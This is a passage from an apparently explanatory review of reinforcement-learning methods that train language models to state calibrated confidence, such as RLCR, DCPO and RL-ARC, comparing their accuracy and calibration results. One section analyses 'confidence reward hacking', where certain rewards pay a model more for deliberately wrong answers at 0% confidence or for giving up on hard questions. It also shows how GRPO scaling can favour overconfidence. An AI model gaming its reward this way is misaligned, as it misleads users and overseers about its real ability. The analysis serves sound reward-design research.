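For comparison, they trained the same base model for correctness only, having it write just its reasoning and answer. They asked this model for its confidence, as a number between 0 and 100, in a sentence appended after its response was complete, so the request had no effect on its accuracy.

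### Results on the training subject

On 1,000 HotpotQA questions with both necessary paragraphs present, the model trained with RLCR answered 62.1% correctly, compared with 63.0% for the model trained only for correctness and 39.7% for the base model. ECE was 0.03 with RLCR and 0.37 with correctness-only training. A model with 63% accuracy would have an ECE of 0.37 if it claimed certainty every time, and the correctness-only model almost did. Its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.50), while the RLCR model's was better than chance (AUROC 0.69).

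The mathematics results were similar. Damani and colleagues trained separate models on 15,000 Big-Math problems with numerical answers, leaving out problems that a small Llama model usually solved. Average accuracy across Big-Math, MATH-500 and GSM8K was 72.7% with RLCR and 72.9% with correctness-only training, up from 56.1% for the base model. ECE was 0.10 with RLCR and 0.26 with correctness-only training.

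They also repeated the HotpotQA comparison with two other models. OLMo-2-7B was 61.3% accurate with RLCR and 61.7% with correctness-only training, and Qwen3-8B was 61.8% and 62.7% accurate, respectively. RLCR reduced calibration error much less for Qwen3-8B, from 0.36 with correctness-only training to 0.23.

These results rule out a large loss of accuracy in these settings, but not a small one. The 95% interval for each HotpotQA accuracy is about ±3 percentage points. It accounts only for the choice of test questions, not for how much the model might differ if it were trained again with the same reward.

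The clearest cost is the length of the responses. The written analysis made the average HotpotQA response 249 tokens long, compared with 92 for the correctness-only model. Damani and colleagues then tested both trained models with and without the analysis:

| Training | Analysis at test time | Tokens | Accuracy (%) | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | No | 92 | 63.0 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
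| Correctness only | Yes | 224 | 62.3 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| RLCR | Yes | 249 | 62.1 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| RLCR | No | 113 | 61.7 | 0.09 | 0.23 |

Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. Asking the correctness-only model for an analysis barely helped, while the RLCR model kept most of its calibration without one. A developer could therefore train with the analysis and leave it out in deployment, where responses would be about 20 tokens longer than the correctness-only model's. The table doesn't show whether training without the analysis would have worked as well, because both RLCR rows come from the same trained model.

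### Larger losses on competition mathematics

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, with its separate thinking phase switched off, on DeepScaler, a set of mathematics problems. They tested it on MATH-500 and on four sets from two American school competitions, the AMC and the harder AIME. Their main result is that RLCR's average accuracy was 4.3 points lower than that of their own method, DCPO.

The correctness-only model was tested with two prompts. The first asked only for a solution, and the model's confidence was taken from its token probabilities. The second also asked the model to state its confidence after the answer, as the RLCR prompt did. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

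| Benchmark | Correctness only, no confidence request | Correctness only, confidence requested | RLCR, confidence requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 90.4 | 88.0 | 90.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 42.5 | 40.0 | 32.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 29.2 | 28.3 | 24.1 |
| AMC 2023 | 76.1 | 72.0 | 75.0 |
| AMC 2024 | 63.9 | 58.9 | 60.5 |
| Average | 60.4 | 57.4 | 56.5 |

On average, RLCR is 3.9 points less accurate than the model trained only for correctness (first column), but the gap shrinks to 0.9 points when that model must also state its confidence as a number (second column). Most of the apparent accuracy loss from calibration training therefore also appears without that training. When both models were asked for their confidence, RLCR was more accurate on three benchmarks and less accurate on the two AIME sets.

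Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. Ma and colleagues averaged four runs on each of the smaller sets, which reduces the effect of randomness in the model's responses but doesn't add problems. In the like-for-like comparison, RLCR trails by about two problems on AIME 2024 and just over one on AIME 2025. The average across benchmarks gives each of these sets the same weight as the 500 problems of MATH-500.

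The two correctness-only columns are also evidence on whether a confidence request lowers accuracy on long answers. The correctness-only model's drop might be due to unfamiliarity, since it had never seen the request in training, but Qwen3-8B also did worse with the request on all five benchmarks before any of this training. Its average fell from 49.0% to 46.4%, with the largest drop on AMC 2024, from 49.4% to 43.3%. Ma and colleagues give no margins of error, and the comparison is a by-product of measuring confidence in two ways. Still, it suggests that one extra line in the prompt can lower the accuracy of a model of this size by two or three points on hard mathematics.

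### The gradient-conflict argument

Ma and colleagues argue that we should expect training a model to state calibrated confidence to lower its accuracy. They consider all the responses a model might write to one question. Accuracy is the probability that a response is right, and confidence is the average of the confidence stated across responses. A gradient is the direction in which changing the model's weights improves an objective fastest.

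Their main assumptions about the model are that its average confidence exceeds its accuracy and that its right responses tend to carry higher confidence than its wrong ones. They also assume that the calibration loss increases with confidence whenever confidence is above accuracy. Under these conditions, they conclude that the gradients for accuracy and calibration point in partly opposite directions, so a small step that improves one would make the other worse.

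Intuitively, training an overconfident model to state lower confidence can also lower its accuracy, because it makes high-confidence responses rarer, and those are more often right. Training for accuracy makes right responses more common. Since these carry higher confidence, the model's average confidence rises even though it was already too high.

However, raising accuracy also narrows the gap between an overconfident model's confidence and its accuracy. Ma and colleagues define the calibration loss using the model's current accuracy, which changes as the weights change, but their proof in the appendix treats accuracy as constant when differentiating the loss.

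Suppose a model solves a problem with a careful method half the time and a hasty method the other half. With the careful method, it is right 80% of the time and states 95% confidence. With the hasty method, it is right 50% of the time and states 85% confidence. Its overall accuracy is 65% and its average confidence is 90%, a gap of 25 points. If training shifts the model entirely to the careful method, accuracy rises to 80% and confidence to 95%, so the gap shrinks to 15 points. Comparing the new confidence with the old accuracy would give a gap of 30 points and wrongly suggest that the gap had grown.

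The same is true in general if the calibration loss is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy. Let *a* be accuracy, *m* average confidence, and *d* the average confidence of right responses minus that of wrong ones. The proof measures the agreement between the two gradients with an inner product, which is negative when they conflict. Its version, with accuracy held fixed, is

−2(*m* − *a*) · *a*(1 − *a*) · *d*

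and this is negative for an overconfident model with positive *d*. The missing term adds 2(*m* − *a*) · *a*(1 − *a*), so the total is

2(*m* − *a*) · *a*(1 − *a*) · (1 − *d*)

Confidence lies between 0 and 1, so *d* can't exceed 1. It equals 1 only if every right response has 100% confidence and every wrong one has 0%, and such a model isn't overconfident. The total is therefore positive, so a small step towards higher accuracy also improves calibration. Other loss functions can give a different sign, but the squared gap meets all the stated conditions, so the proposition doesn't hold in general.

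### Training steps and the best possible result

Even a valid proof of conflicting gradients wouldn't contradict the theorem of Damani and colleagues. Their theorem describes the responses that earn the highest expected reward. In the example above, the model would earn that reward by always using the careful method and stating 80%, with no trade-off between accuracy and calibration. The proposition describes a small step from the model's current state, and two objectives can require opposing steps at one point in training and still have the same optimum. However, the theorem doesn't guarantee that a limited number of updates will bring a model close to that optimum.

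RLCR could also slow learning because it gives one reward to the whole response, so the stated confidence affects whether training reinforces the reasoning. Suppose a model writes eight responses to a hard problem and all are wrong. Seven state 90% confidence and one states 60%. Correctness-only training gives every response a reward of 0, so the model doesn't change. RLCR gives −0.81 to each of the seven and −0.36 to the other. Training then makes every token of the 60% response more likely, including the reasoning that led to the wrong answer.

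Standard GRPO makes this effect larger. Because it divides by the standard deviation, the response at 60% gets the same boost that the only right answer among eight responses would get in correctness-only training. Without the division, its boost is less than half as large as that right answer's. Over many questions, much of this influence on the reasoning should average out, but it adds noise, especially on problems the model almost always gets wrong.

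RLCR also weakens the signal from rare successes. At a stated confidence of *q*, a right answer earns 2*q* more than a wrong one, so the difference is only 0.2 at 10% confidence. In correctness-only training, it is always 1. Dividing by the standard deviation compensates for this if all the responses state the same confidence, so the effect matters more in the version of Damani and colleagues, which omits that step. Both effects follow from the reward formula and would be strongest on hard problems such as those in AIME, but no experiment in these papers isolates them. Ma and colleagues report that gradient size fluctuated more with RLCR than with DCPO, which is consistent with a noisier signal.

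### Separate rewards for the answer and the number

Decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO), a method from Ma and colleagues, gives separate rewards to different parts of the response. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. The reasoning and answer tokens get the usual reward of 1 or 0, and the confidence tokens get a reward for calibration. The algorithm compares each reward with the group average for that reward and applies the result only to the matching tokens, so a badly chosen confidence number no longer counts against good reasoning.

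The calibration reward is the negative of the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target. The target is the average of the response's own outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the group's accuracy. If six of eight responses are right, group accuracy is 0.75, so the target is 0.875 for a right response and 0.375 for a wrong one. Group accuracy is included because it varies less than a single outcome, with one-eighth of the variance when the eight responses are independent. Including the individual outcome rewards the model for stating higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones.

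Ma and colleagues tested DCPO on three models. The table shows average results over the five mathematics benchmarks and over three programming benchmarks.

| Model and subject | Accuracy, correctness only (%) | Accuracy, RLCR (%) | Accuracy, DCPO (%) | ECE, RLCR | ECE, DCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 60.4 | 56.5 | 60.8 | 0.139 | 0.128 |
| Qwen3-14B, mathematics | 64.3 | 59.8 | 64.5 | 0.140 | 0.135 |
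| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 14.1 | 10.6 | 14.1 | 0.334 | 0.315 |
| Qwen3-8B, programming | 51.4 | 48.2 | 51.5 | 0.186 | 0.175 |

DCPO matches the accuracy of correctness-only training in every row, and its calibration is slightly better than RLCR's. It used the same kind of confidence request as RLCR, so the request alone can't explain RLCR's lower accuracy. Training with DCPO seems to recover any accuracy Qwen3-8B loses when it first has to state a number.

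The results for the other two models are also harder to attribute to a few competition problems. With both, RLCR scored below correctness-only training on all five benchmarks. With Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on MATH-500 was 28.8% with RLCR and 36.3% with correctness-only training, a difference of nearly 40 problems.

It is less clear which part of DCPO prevents the loss. When Ma and colleagues removed the separation and kept the other changes, average accuracy on Qwen3-8B fell from 60.8% to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258, which supports their explanation. But accuracy also ranged from 58.7% to 61.1% across five settings that kept the separation and changed only the balance between group accuracy and individual outcome in the confidence target. The reasoning tokens had the same correctness reward in all five, so this spread must come from the weights that both tasks share or from chance differences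 between runs. Either could also explain a gap of one or two points between methods.

The calibration reward also has a theoretical weakness. Ma and colleagues justify the target with a theorem about strictly proper scoring rules, but the reward uses absolute error, which is not a strictly proper scoring rule. Suppose again that six of eight responses are right and the model can't tell which. Stating the true probability of 75% gives an expected error of 0.188, while stating 87.5% gives 0.125, so the reward favours overconfidence in this case. The low measured calibration error suggests this did little harm on these benchmarks.

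Damani and colleagues had tried a related form of separation on HotpotQA. They took the finished correctness-only model and trained it further on the Brier term alone, applied only to the analysis and confidence tokens. Accuracy was 62.0%, compared with 62.1% for RLCR, and calibration was worse, with an ECE of 0.08 and an AUROC of 0.53. RLCR had lost almost no accuracy on this task, so separation had little to recover. This result doesn't contradict DCPO's, because their variant stopped rewarding correct answers in the second stage, whereas DCPO trains both parts together.

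### A second comparison with RLCR

*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) reran RLCR and correctness-only training as baselines for its own method. Each cell below gives accuracy in per cent, then ECE, both measured on the subject used in training.

| Model and training subject | Correctness only | RLCR | RL-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 56.9 / 0.40 | 54.8 / 0.22 | 56.5 / 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 56.3 / 0.43 | 54.7 / 0.07 | 55.1 / 0.06 |
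| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 66.6 / 0.32 | 66.0 / 0.16 | 66.1 / 0.15 |
| Llama-8B (distilled from DeepSeek-R1), mathematics | 59.5 / 0.35 | 52.1 / 0.29 | 56.7 / 0.25 |

RLCR produced lower accuracy than correctness-only training in all four comparisons, by between 0.6 and 7.4 points. The Llama model had the largest loss, and about five of its 7.4 points come from AMC 2023, which has 40 problems. It solved 70% of them after correctness-only training and 45% after RLCR, a difference of ten problems. The loss on Qwen2.5-7B comes mostly from MATH-500, where accuracy was 64% with correctness-only training and 57% with RLCR. Damani and colleagues had found almost no difference between the two training methods with the same model on the same benchmark.

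RL-ARC (reinforcement learning with auxiliary reasoning confidence) requires the model to state two confidences, one in its reasoning and one in its answer. If the answer is right, RL-ARC takes the RLCR reward and subtracts 0.4 times the squared difference between the two confidences. If the answer is wrong, it instead subtracts 0.15 times the square of the reasoning confidence. A right answer with 90% answer confidence and 60% reasoning confidence therefore earns the RLCR reward of 0.99 minus 0.036, or 0.954. This is meant to discourage high confidence in an answer when the model has expressed doubt about the reasoning behind it.

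These extra terms slightly favour underconfidence. If an answer has a 50% chance of being right, stating about 47% confidence maximises the expected reward. A control experiment by Lee and Lee suggests that much of RL-ARC's benefit for Qwen2.5-7B came from lowering its confidence overall. The Brier score on mathematics was 0.41 with correctness-only training and 0.23 with RL-ARC. When they randomly reassigned RL-ARC's confidence numbers among the answers, the score rose only to 0.25.

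The accuracy advantage of RL-ARC over RLCR is also uncertain. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on mathematics ranged from 54.1% to 57.6% with different weights on the two extra terms, without a consistent pattern. This 3.5-point range is wider than the gap between RLCR and either of the other methods on the same model. Lee and Lee report no repeated training runs or margins of error for these results.

### Which differences could explain the disagreement?

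The three papers contain twelve comparisons of RLCR with correctness-only training on the subject the models were trained on, and RLCR's average accuracy was lower in all twelve. The losses were 0.2 to 0.9 points in Damani and colleagues, 0.6 to 7.4 in Lee and Lee, and 3.2 to 4.5 in Ma and colleagues. Some of these comparisons share a model or test questions, so they aren't independent, and most of the small differences could individually be due to chance. But if RLCR didn't lower accuracy, it should have scored higher in at least a few of the comparisons.

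The choice of model doesn't explain the range. All three papers include Qwen3-8B, and RLCR lowered its accuracy by 0.9 points on HotpotQA, 0.6 points in Lee and Lee's mathematics tests and 3.9 points in those of Ma and colleagues.

The training data explain part of the difference. Correctness-only training raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on HotpotQA only from 61.1% to 62.7%, so RLCR had little improvement to lose. On Ma and colleagues' mathematics benchmarks, the same training raised the model's accuracy by more than 11 points. Hard competition problems also counted for more in their average, because four of their five benchmarks were AIME or AMC sets, while Damani and colleagues used no separate set from either competition. But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, since RLCR lowered Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2024 by just one problem in Lee and Lee's tests.

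The choice of baseline matters most for Qwen3-8B in the study by Ma and colleagues. RLCR trails the correctness-only baseline by 3.9 points, but by only 0.9 when the baseline's prompt also includes the confidence request. Ma and colleagues don't report this second comparison for the larger Qwen model, Llama or programming, so the size of the like-for-like loss in those cases is unknown.

Finally, the research groups trained RLCR somewhat differently. Ma and colleagues asked for a number right after the answer, without a written analysis, and used groups of eight responses instead of 32. They describe GRPO with the division by the standard deviation and mention no exception for RLCR. Their RLCR model mostly stated extreme confidence values, while the one Damani and colleagues trained on HotpotQA with the same reward formula used the whole range, with many values between 40% and 80%. Each group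 also had more reason to tune its own method than a competitor's.

RLCR probably lowers accuracy by about a point in favorable setups and by several points in unfavorable ones. Hard problems and small groups of responses are likely causes of the larger losses, though DCPO's results suggest that even these are avoidable. Confirming this would require training each method several times on the same data, with the confidence request in every prompt, and changing only the reward and the tokens it applies to.

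## Why can a reward for stated confidence pay a model to answer wrongly?

A model that gives an absurd answer can be certain that the answer is wrong, so it is perfectly calibrated if it states 0% confidence. A reward that depends heavily on calibration can therefore be higher, on average, for a deliberate error than for a serious attempt at a hard question. RLCR's reward, which is the correctness reward minus the squared error of the stated confidence, never favors a deliberate error in this way. If the squared error counted double, though, a deliberate error would get a higher average reward on every question that the model is more likely than not to get wrong.

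### Choosing the number and choosing the answer

Let *c* be the confidence that a model states (here it no longer stands for the outcome) and *p* the true probability that its answer is right. A right answer earns *f*(*c*) and a wrong one earns *g*(*c*), so the average reward is

*E*(*c*, *p*) = *p* · *f*(*c*) + (1 − *p*) · *g*(*c*)

Under a proper scoring rule, this average is highest when *c* = *p*. The Brier term, for example, subtracts the squared error, so *f*(*c*) = −(1 − *c*)² and *g*(*c*) = −*c*². Multiplying out gives

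*E*(*c*, *p*) = −(*c* − *p*)² − *p*(1 − *p*)

Once the model has settled on an answer, *p* is fixed, and the best it can do is state *c* = *p*. But the model can change *p* by choosing a different answer. The loss *p*(1 − *p*) is largest at *p* = 50% and zero when the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. On a hard question, the model may have no way of finding an answer that is certain to be right, but it can always avoid the loss by giving one that is certain to be wrong and stating *c* = 0.

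### A 30% question under four rewards

Suppose someone asks a model when a small railway bridge opened. The model's best guess is 1874, which has a 30% chance of being right. It can answer 1874 and state 30% confidence, or answer "the year 3000" and state 0%.

The table compares four rewards for the honest attempt. One uses the log score, another proper scoring rule. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, so it is ln *c* for a right answer and ln(1 − *c*) for a wrong one.

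| Reward | If 1874 is right | If 1874 is wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier term alone | −0.49 | −0.09 | −0.21 |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier term | 0.02 | −0.18 | −0.12 |
| Correctness plus the log score | −0.20 | −0.36 | −0.31 |
| RLCR (correctness minus the Brier term) | 0.51 | −0.09 | +0.09 |

The deliberate error scores 0 in every row, so it beats the honest attempt under every reward except RLCR. With the log score, the model would score higher by answering the year 3000 even if 1874 were right, because the penalty for stating only 30% confidence is larger than the bonus for a right answer.

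The same calculation works for any probability. If the model states its true probability *c*, its average reward is as follows:

| Reward | Average for an honest attempt | Deliberate error pays more when |
|---|---|---|
| Brier term alone | −*c*(1 − *c*) | *c* is below 1 |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier term | *c*(2*c* − 1) | *c* is below 0.5 |
| Correctness plus the log score | *c* + *c* ln *c* + (1 − *c*) ln(1 − *c*) | *c* is below about 0.648 |
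| RLCR | *c*² | never |

If the Brier term has weight *k*, a model that states its true chance *c* of being correct gets an average reward of *c*(1 − *k*(1 − *c*)). This is negative when *c* is below 1 − 1/*k*, so the model would score higher by deliberately answering wrongly with zero confidence, which gives a reward of 0. The threshold is 50% for *k* = 2 and 75% for *k* = 4. RLCR uses *k* = 1, the largest weight at which a deliberate error never scores higher on average.

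Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this behaviour confidence reward hacking. It includes abstaining if the grader counts "I don't know" as wrong. The incentive applies only below some level of confidence, so a model could give up on hard questions while still improving on easy ones. Tan and colleagues point out that overall accuracy might then rise during training and hide the problem. Where accuracy fell in their own experiments, it fell mostly on harder questions.

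### Why RLCR's reward is safe

Damani and colleagues prove that RLCR pays the most for the answer most likely to be right, stated with its true probability. The reason is visible in the average reward, which simplifies to

*E*(*c*, *p*) = *p*² − (*c* − *p*)²

A wrong number can only reduce this, and with the right number the model earns *p*², which grows as the answer gets better.

They also show which other scoring rules could replace the Brier term. Let *S*(*c*, 1) be the loss for stating confidence *c* when the answer is right, and *S*(*c*, 0) the loss when it is wrong. The extra loss from being right instead of wrong, *S*(*c*, 1) − *S*(*c*, 0), must stay below some fixed number λ at every *c*. This extra loss is large at low confidence, because the scoring rule then penalizes a right answer more than a wrong one. If the bonus for correctness is at least λ, a right answer earns more than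 a wrong one at every stated confidence. A model that finds a better answer then earns more even if it doesn't change its stated confidence, and more still if it also corrects that confidence.

For the Brier term, the difference is 1 − 2*c*, which is at most 1, so RLCR's bonus of 1 is just large enough. Doubling the Brier term doubles the required bonus. For the log score, the difference is ln((1 − *c*)/*c*), which is 4.6 at 1% confidence and 9.2 at 0.01%. It grows without limit as *c* approaches 0, so no fixed bonus is large enough.

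### Which rewards are impossible to game this way?

RLCR pays the same bonus for every right answer, whatever the stated confidence. Tan and colleagues allow the bonus to vary with confidence and ask which pairs of *f* and *g* are safe. They set three requirements:

| Requirement | In plain words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Higher confidence earns more if the answer is right and loses more if it is wrong | *f*(*c*) rises with *c*, and *g*(*c*) falls |
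| Proper scoring | For any answer, the true probability is the best number to state | for every *p*, *E*(*c*, *p*) is highest at *c* = *p* |
| Best effort | A model that states its true probability earns more with a better answer | *c* · *f*(*c*) + (1 − *c*) · *g*(*c*) rises with *c* |

There is also a weak version of each requirement, which allows ties. For smooth *f* and *g*, Tan and colleagues prove that a reward meets the weak versions exactly when some function *h*(*c*), which is never positive, satisfies

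*f*′(*c*) = (*c* − 1) · *h*(*c*) and *g*′(*c*) = *c* · *h*(*c*)

and *f* is at least as large as *g* as confidence approaches 0. (*f*′ and *g*′ are the slopes of *f* and *g*.) If *h* is always negative, the reward also meets the strict versions. For RLCR, *h* is −2 everywhere.

The slopes determine how much reward a model gains or loses by raising its stated confidence. At confidence *c*, a small increase must lose *c*/(1 − *c*) times as much reward if the answer is wrong as it gains if the answer is right. At 75%, the loss is three times the gain, so the increase breaks even on average when the answer has a 75% chance of being right. It raises the average reward if the chance is higher and lowers it if the chance is lower.

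The condition at zero confidence rules out deliberate errors because *f* rises and *g* falls, so the advantage of a right answer over a wrong one is smallest there. If that advantage isn't negative at zero, it isn't negative at any confidence. A developer can therefore test a proper scoring reward by comparing the rewards for a right and a wrong answer at 0% confidence. With RLCR, both are 0, so it passes. With the doubled Brier term, they are −1 and 0, so the reward fails. Correctness-only training gives 1 and 0 and passes, but its *h* is zero, so the model has no reason to state one confidence rather than another.

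A reward that fails the test can still encourage small improvements. With the doubled Brier term, the average reward for an honest attempt falls from 0 at no chance of success to −0.125 at a 25% chance, then rises back to 0 at 50%. A model with a 40% chance would earn more by improving slightly on the question, but still more by giving up.

This also affects a method that Tan and colleagues suggest for developers who want a model to give up below a chosen confidence *t*. The method subtracts the constants *f*(*t*) and *g*(*t*) from a safe reward's values for right and wrong answers. When applied to RLCR, it gives an honest attempt an average reward of (*c* − *t*)², which does start to rise at *t*. But a deliberate error at 0% confidence now receives *t*², so an attempt has the higher average reward only when *c* is above 2*t*. A developer who chose a threshold of 40% would encourage the model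 to give up on every question where its chance of being right was below 80%.

### Clipping the log score

The log score fails because its penalty for a right answer at very low confidence has no limit. Clipping limits the penalty by replacing confidences too close to 0 or 1 with less extreme ones. Tan and colleagues ask for a whole number from 0 to 100 and convert 0 to 1/202, or about 0.5%, and 100 to about 99.5%. The penalty for a right answer at the lowest confidence is then ln 202, or about 5.3.

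That is still far more than a bonus of 1, so the log score needs a smaller weight as well as clipping. Multiplying it by 1/ln 202, or about 0.19, means that a right answer at the lowest confidence earns exactly 0 and a wrong one earns slightly less than 0, so the reward passes the test. On the bridge question, the honest attempt then earns +0.18 on average. Without clipping, the same weight would still favour deliberate errors only when the chance of being right is below about 1.3%.

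Restricting the model to whole percentages does little harm to calibration because, under a safe reward, the best number to state is always the whole percentage just below or just above the true probability.

### From a penalty for wrong answers to a confidence reward

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes a different way to discourage guessing. (*Nature* later published it as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).) The evaluator puts a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. Initially, the model does not have to state its confidence. India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT also penalised wrong answers, and candidates knew the rules in advance.

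With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The preprint lists the penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3.) An answer with an 80% chance of being right scores an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so the model should give it. At 70%, the average is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it should abstain. In general, an answer that is right with probability *p* scores an average of (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*), which is positive only when *p* is above the threshold. The model never gains by answering wrongly on purpose, because abstaining always scores higher than a wrong answer.

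In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to train a model on this rule by putting a random threshold in each prompt. The model's refusal rate barely changed with the threshold, and it refused too often even at *t* = 0, where it should always answer. They then had the model state a confidence and used a program to apply the rule. The program counts the answer at every threshold below the stated confidence and treats it as an abstention at every threshold above.

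A small version with four thresholds, 0%, 25%, 50% and 75%, shows how this rewards honest numbers. The penalties for a wrong answer are 0, 1/3, 1 and 3. Suppose the answer has a 60% chance of being right:

| Stated confidence | Thresholds where the answer counts | Total if right | Total if wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0%, 25% | 2 | −0.33 | 1.07 |
| 60% | 0%, 25%, 50% | 3 | −1.33 | 1.27 |
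| 80% | all four | 4 | −4.33 | 0.67 |

Stating 40% keeps the answer from counting at the 50% threshold, where it would gain points on average. Stating 80% makes it count at the 75% threshold, where it loses points on average. Stating the true probability makes the answer count at exactly the thresholds where it gains points on average, so an honest attempt can't average less than 0, the score for a deliberate error stated at 0%.

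With a continuous range of thresholds, the sum becomes an integral. If the threshold *t* has weight *w*(*t*), the rewards are

*f*(*c*) = ∫₀ᶜ *w*(*t*) d*t* and *g*(*c*) = −∫₀ᶜ *w*(*t*) · *t*/(1 − *t*) d*t*

Setting *w*(*t*) = 2(1 − *t*) gives *f*(*c*) = 2*c* − *c*² and *g*(*c*) = −*c*², which is RLCR's reward. Wu and colleagues reached the same formula by rescaling the rewards at each threshold to 1 for a right answer, 2*t* − 1 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, then averaging over all thresholds with equal weight. When they gave more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, they got a clipped log reward.

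Tan and colleagues also prove the converse, that every reward meeting their weak requirements is a weighted sum of this kind, plus a constant for right answers and an equal or smaller constant for wrong ones. A developer who designs a safe reward is therefore choosing how much weight to give each threshold.

That choice affects which mistakes in the stated confidence reduce the reward most. Giving equal weight to the original penalties, without rescaling them, produces *f*(*c*) = *c* and *g*(*c*) = *c* + ln(1 − *c*). If the true probability is 70%, stating 90% earns 0.13 less on average than stating 70%, and stating 50% earns 0.05 less. Under RLCR's reward, the loss is 0.04 in both cases. Neither reward gives a model a reason to answer wrongly on purpose, but a model that can't judge its chances exactly has more reason to err towards low numbers when the high thresholds count for more.

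### What the theory assumes

These results assume that the grader is correct. If it rejects one right answer in ten, an answer with an 80% chance of being right has a 72% chance of earning the bonus, and the model maximises its reward by stating 72%. The right answer is also sometimes unclear. In Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA training, many questions lacked the necessary paragraphs, and the grader required an exact match with the reference answer. Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model that lacks the necessary information should say so with 100% confidence or guess with confidence near 0%. The grader determines whether the first response counts as a correct answer or an abstention.

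The theory also covers only a single answer that is either right or wrong. A report with ten claims, eight of them true, has no single probability of being right. Wu and colleagues extend their method to individual claims, but they had no labels for those claims and trained on whether the final answer was right.

Even with a perfect grader and a single answer, the training algorithm may not lead the model to the response with the highest average reward, and it can even change which response training favors in the long run. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found that standard GRPO does this. They trained models to predict the probability of yes-or-no events, with the log score as the reward. The models stated only a probability and had no answer to choose, so honest probabilities should have received the highest average reward.

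Bereket and Leskovec simulated 10,000 questions in 20 categories, each with its own true rate of "yes" answers. A minimal model learned to choose a probability from 1% to 99% for each category. After training with standard GRPO, it chose 1% for categories with a true rate below half and 99% for those with a rate above half. They also used data from real experiments to train Qwen3-4B to predict whether disabling one gene would strongly affect a particular pattern of gene activity.

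| Task | ECE, standard GRPO | ECE, without dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated categories | 0.239 | 0.002 |
| Gene experiments | 0.292 | 0.036 |

Accuracy was almost the same either way, counting any prediction above 50% as a "yes". Two other training algorithms, PPO and RLOO, also gave well-calibrated predictions on both tasks.

The cause is GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose an event happens 80% of the time, and a group has two responses, one stating 80% and the other 90%. When the event happens, the 90% response earns 0.12 more than the other. When it doesn't, the 90% response earns 0.69 less. Averaged over many such events, the 80% response earns more, because 0.2 × 0.69 is greater than 0.8 × 0.12. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the two differences equal in size. The 90% response then comes out ahead on average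 because it earns more four times out of five, so training pushes the model towards overconfidence.

In this experiment, all the responses in a group faced the same outcome. When a model states confidence in its own answers, some responses in a group may be right and others wrong, so the effect could be weaker. But if the model gives the same answer every time, the responses are all right or all wrong, and the same problem arises. Tan and colleagues left out the division, as Damani and colleagues had. Ma and colleagues appear to have kept it, which may help explain the extreme confidence values of their RLCR model.

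The division could also bring back the incentive for deliberate errors that RLCR's formula removes. Suppose half the responses to the bridge question answer 1874 at 30%, and half answer "the year 3000" at 0%. If 1874 is right, the honest responses earn 0.51 more than the deliberate errors, and if it is wrong, they earn 0.09 less. Over many questions like this one, the large gains outweigh the small losses. But if the algorithm scales every gain and loss to the same size, the honest responses lose 70% of the time, and training favours the deliberate errors. The same would happen whenever the answer in the honest responses is right less than half the time. This is an inference from the two formulas, and none of these papers tests it. It also requires the model to make some deliberate errors already, since training can't reinforce something the model never does.

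*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure of training with stated thresholds partly to the same division. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a threshold of 50% and 9 points at 90%. But in a group of four wrong answers and four abstentions, each wrong answer gets −1 and each abstention +1 after the division, whichever threshold was set. This removes the difference in penalty that should teach the model to treat the two thresholds differently. The difference can survive only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions together, which He and colleagues found were rare.

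They removed the division, but the penalty grows without limit as the threshold approaches 100%, so questions with high thresholds could then dominate training. To prevent this, they multiplied all the rewards at threshold *t* by (1 − *t*)ᵇ and raised *b* gradually from 0 to 1. This scales the rewards for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions by the same factor, so the best decision stays the same. With Qwen3-4B-Base, raising the threshold in the prompt from 10% to 90% increased abstentions from about 19% to 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks. Accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still well below the 90% threshold.

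## Does calibration learned on one subject carry over to another?

Calibration learned on one subject carries over only in part. Damani and colleagues found that models trained with RLCR on one subject still tended to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones on other subjects, but their stated confidence matched their accuracy much less closely. A model trained on HotpotQA had an ECE of 0.03 on that dataset and an average of 0.21 on six others. The calibration errors were largest where the new questions were much easier or much harder than the training questions.

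### Level, ranking and accuracy

When a model answers questions on a new subject, three things can change: its accuracy, how well its confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones (measured by AUROC), and how high its confidence is relative to its accuracy. One of these can get worse while another stays the same.

Suppose a model has only two levels of confidence, "sure" and "unsure". On every subject, it is sure of 80% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. It gets 80 of 100 easy questions right and 30 of 100 hard ones.

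| | Easy set: right, wrong | Share right | Hard set: right, wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 64, 6 | 91% | 24, 21 | 53% |
| Unsure | 16, 14 | 53% | 6, 49 | 11% |

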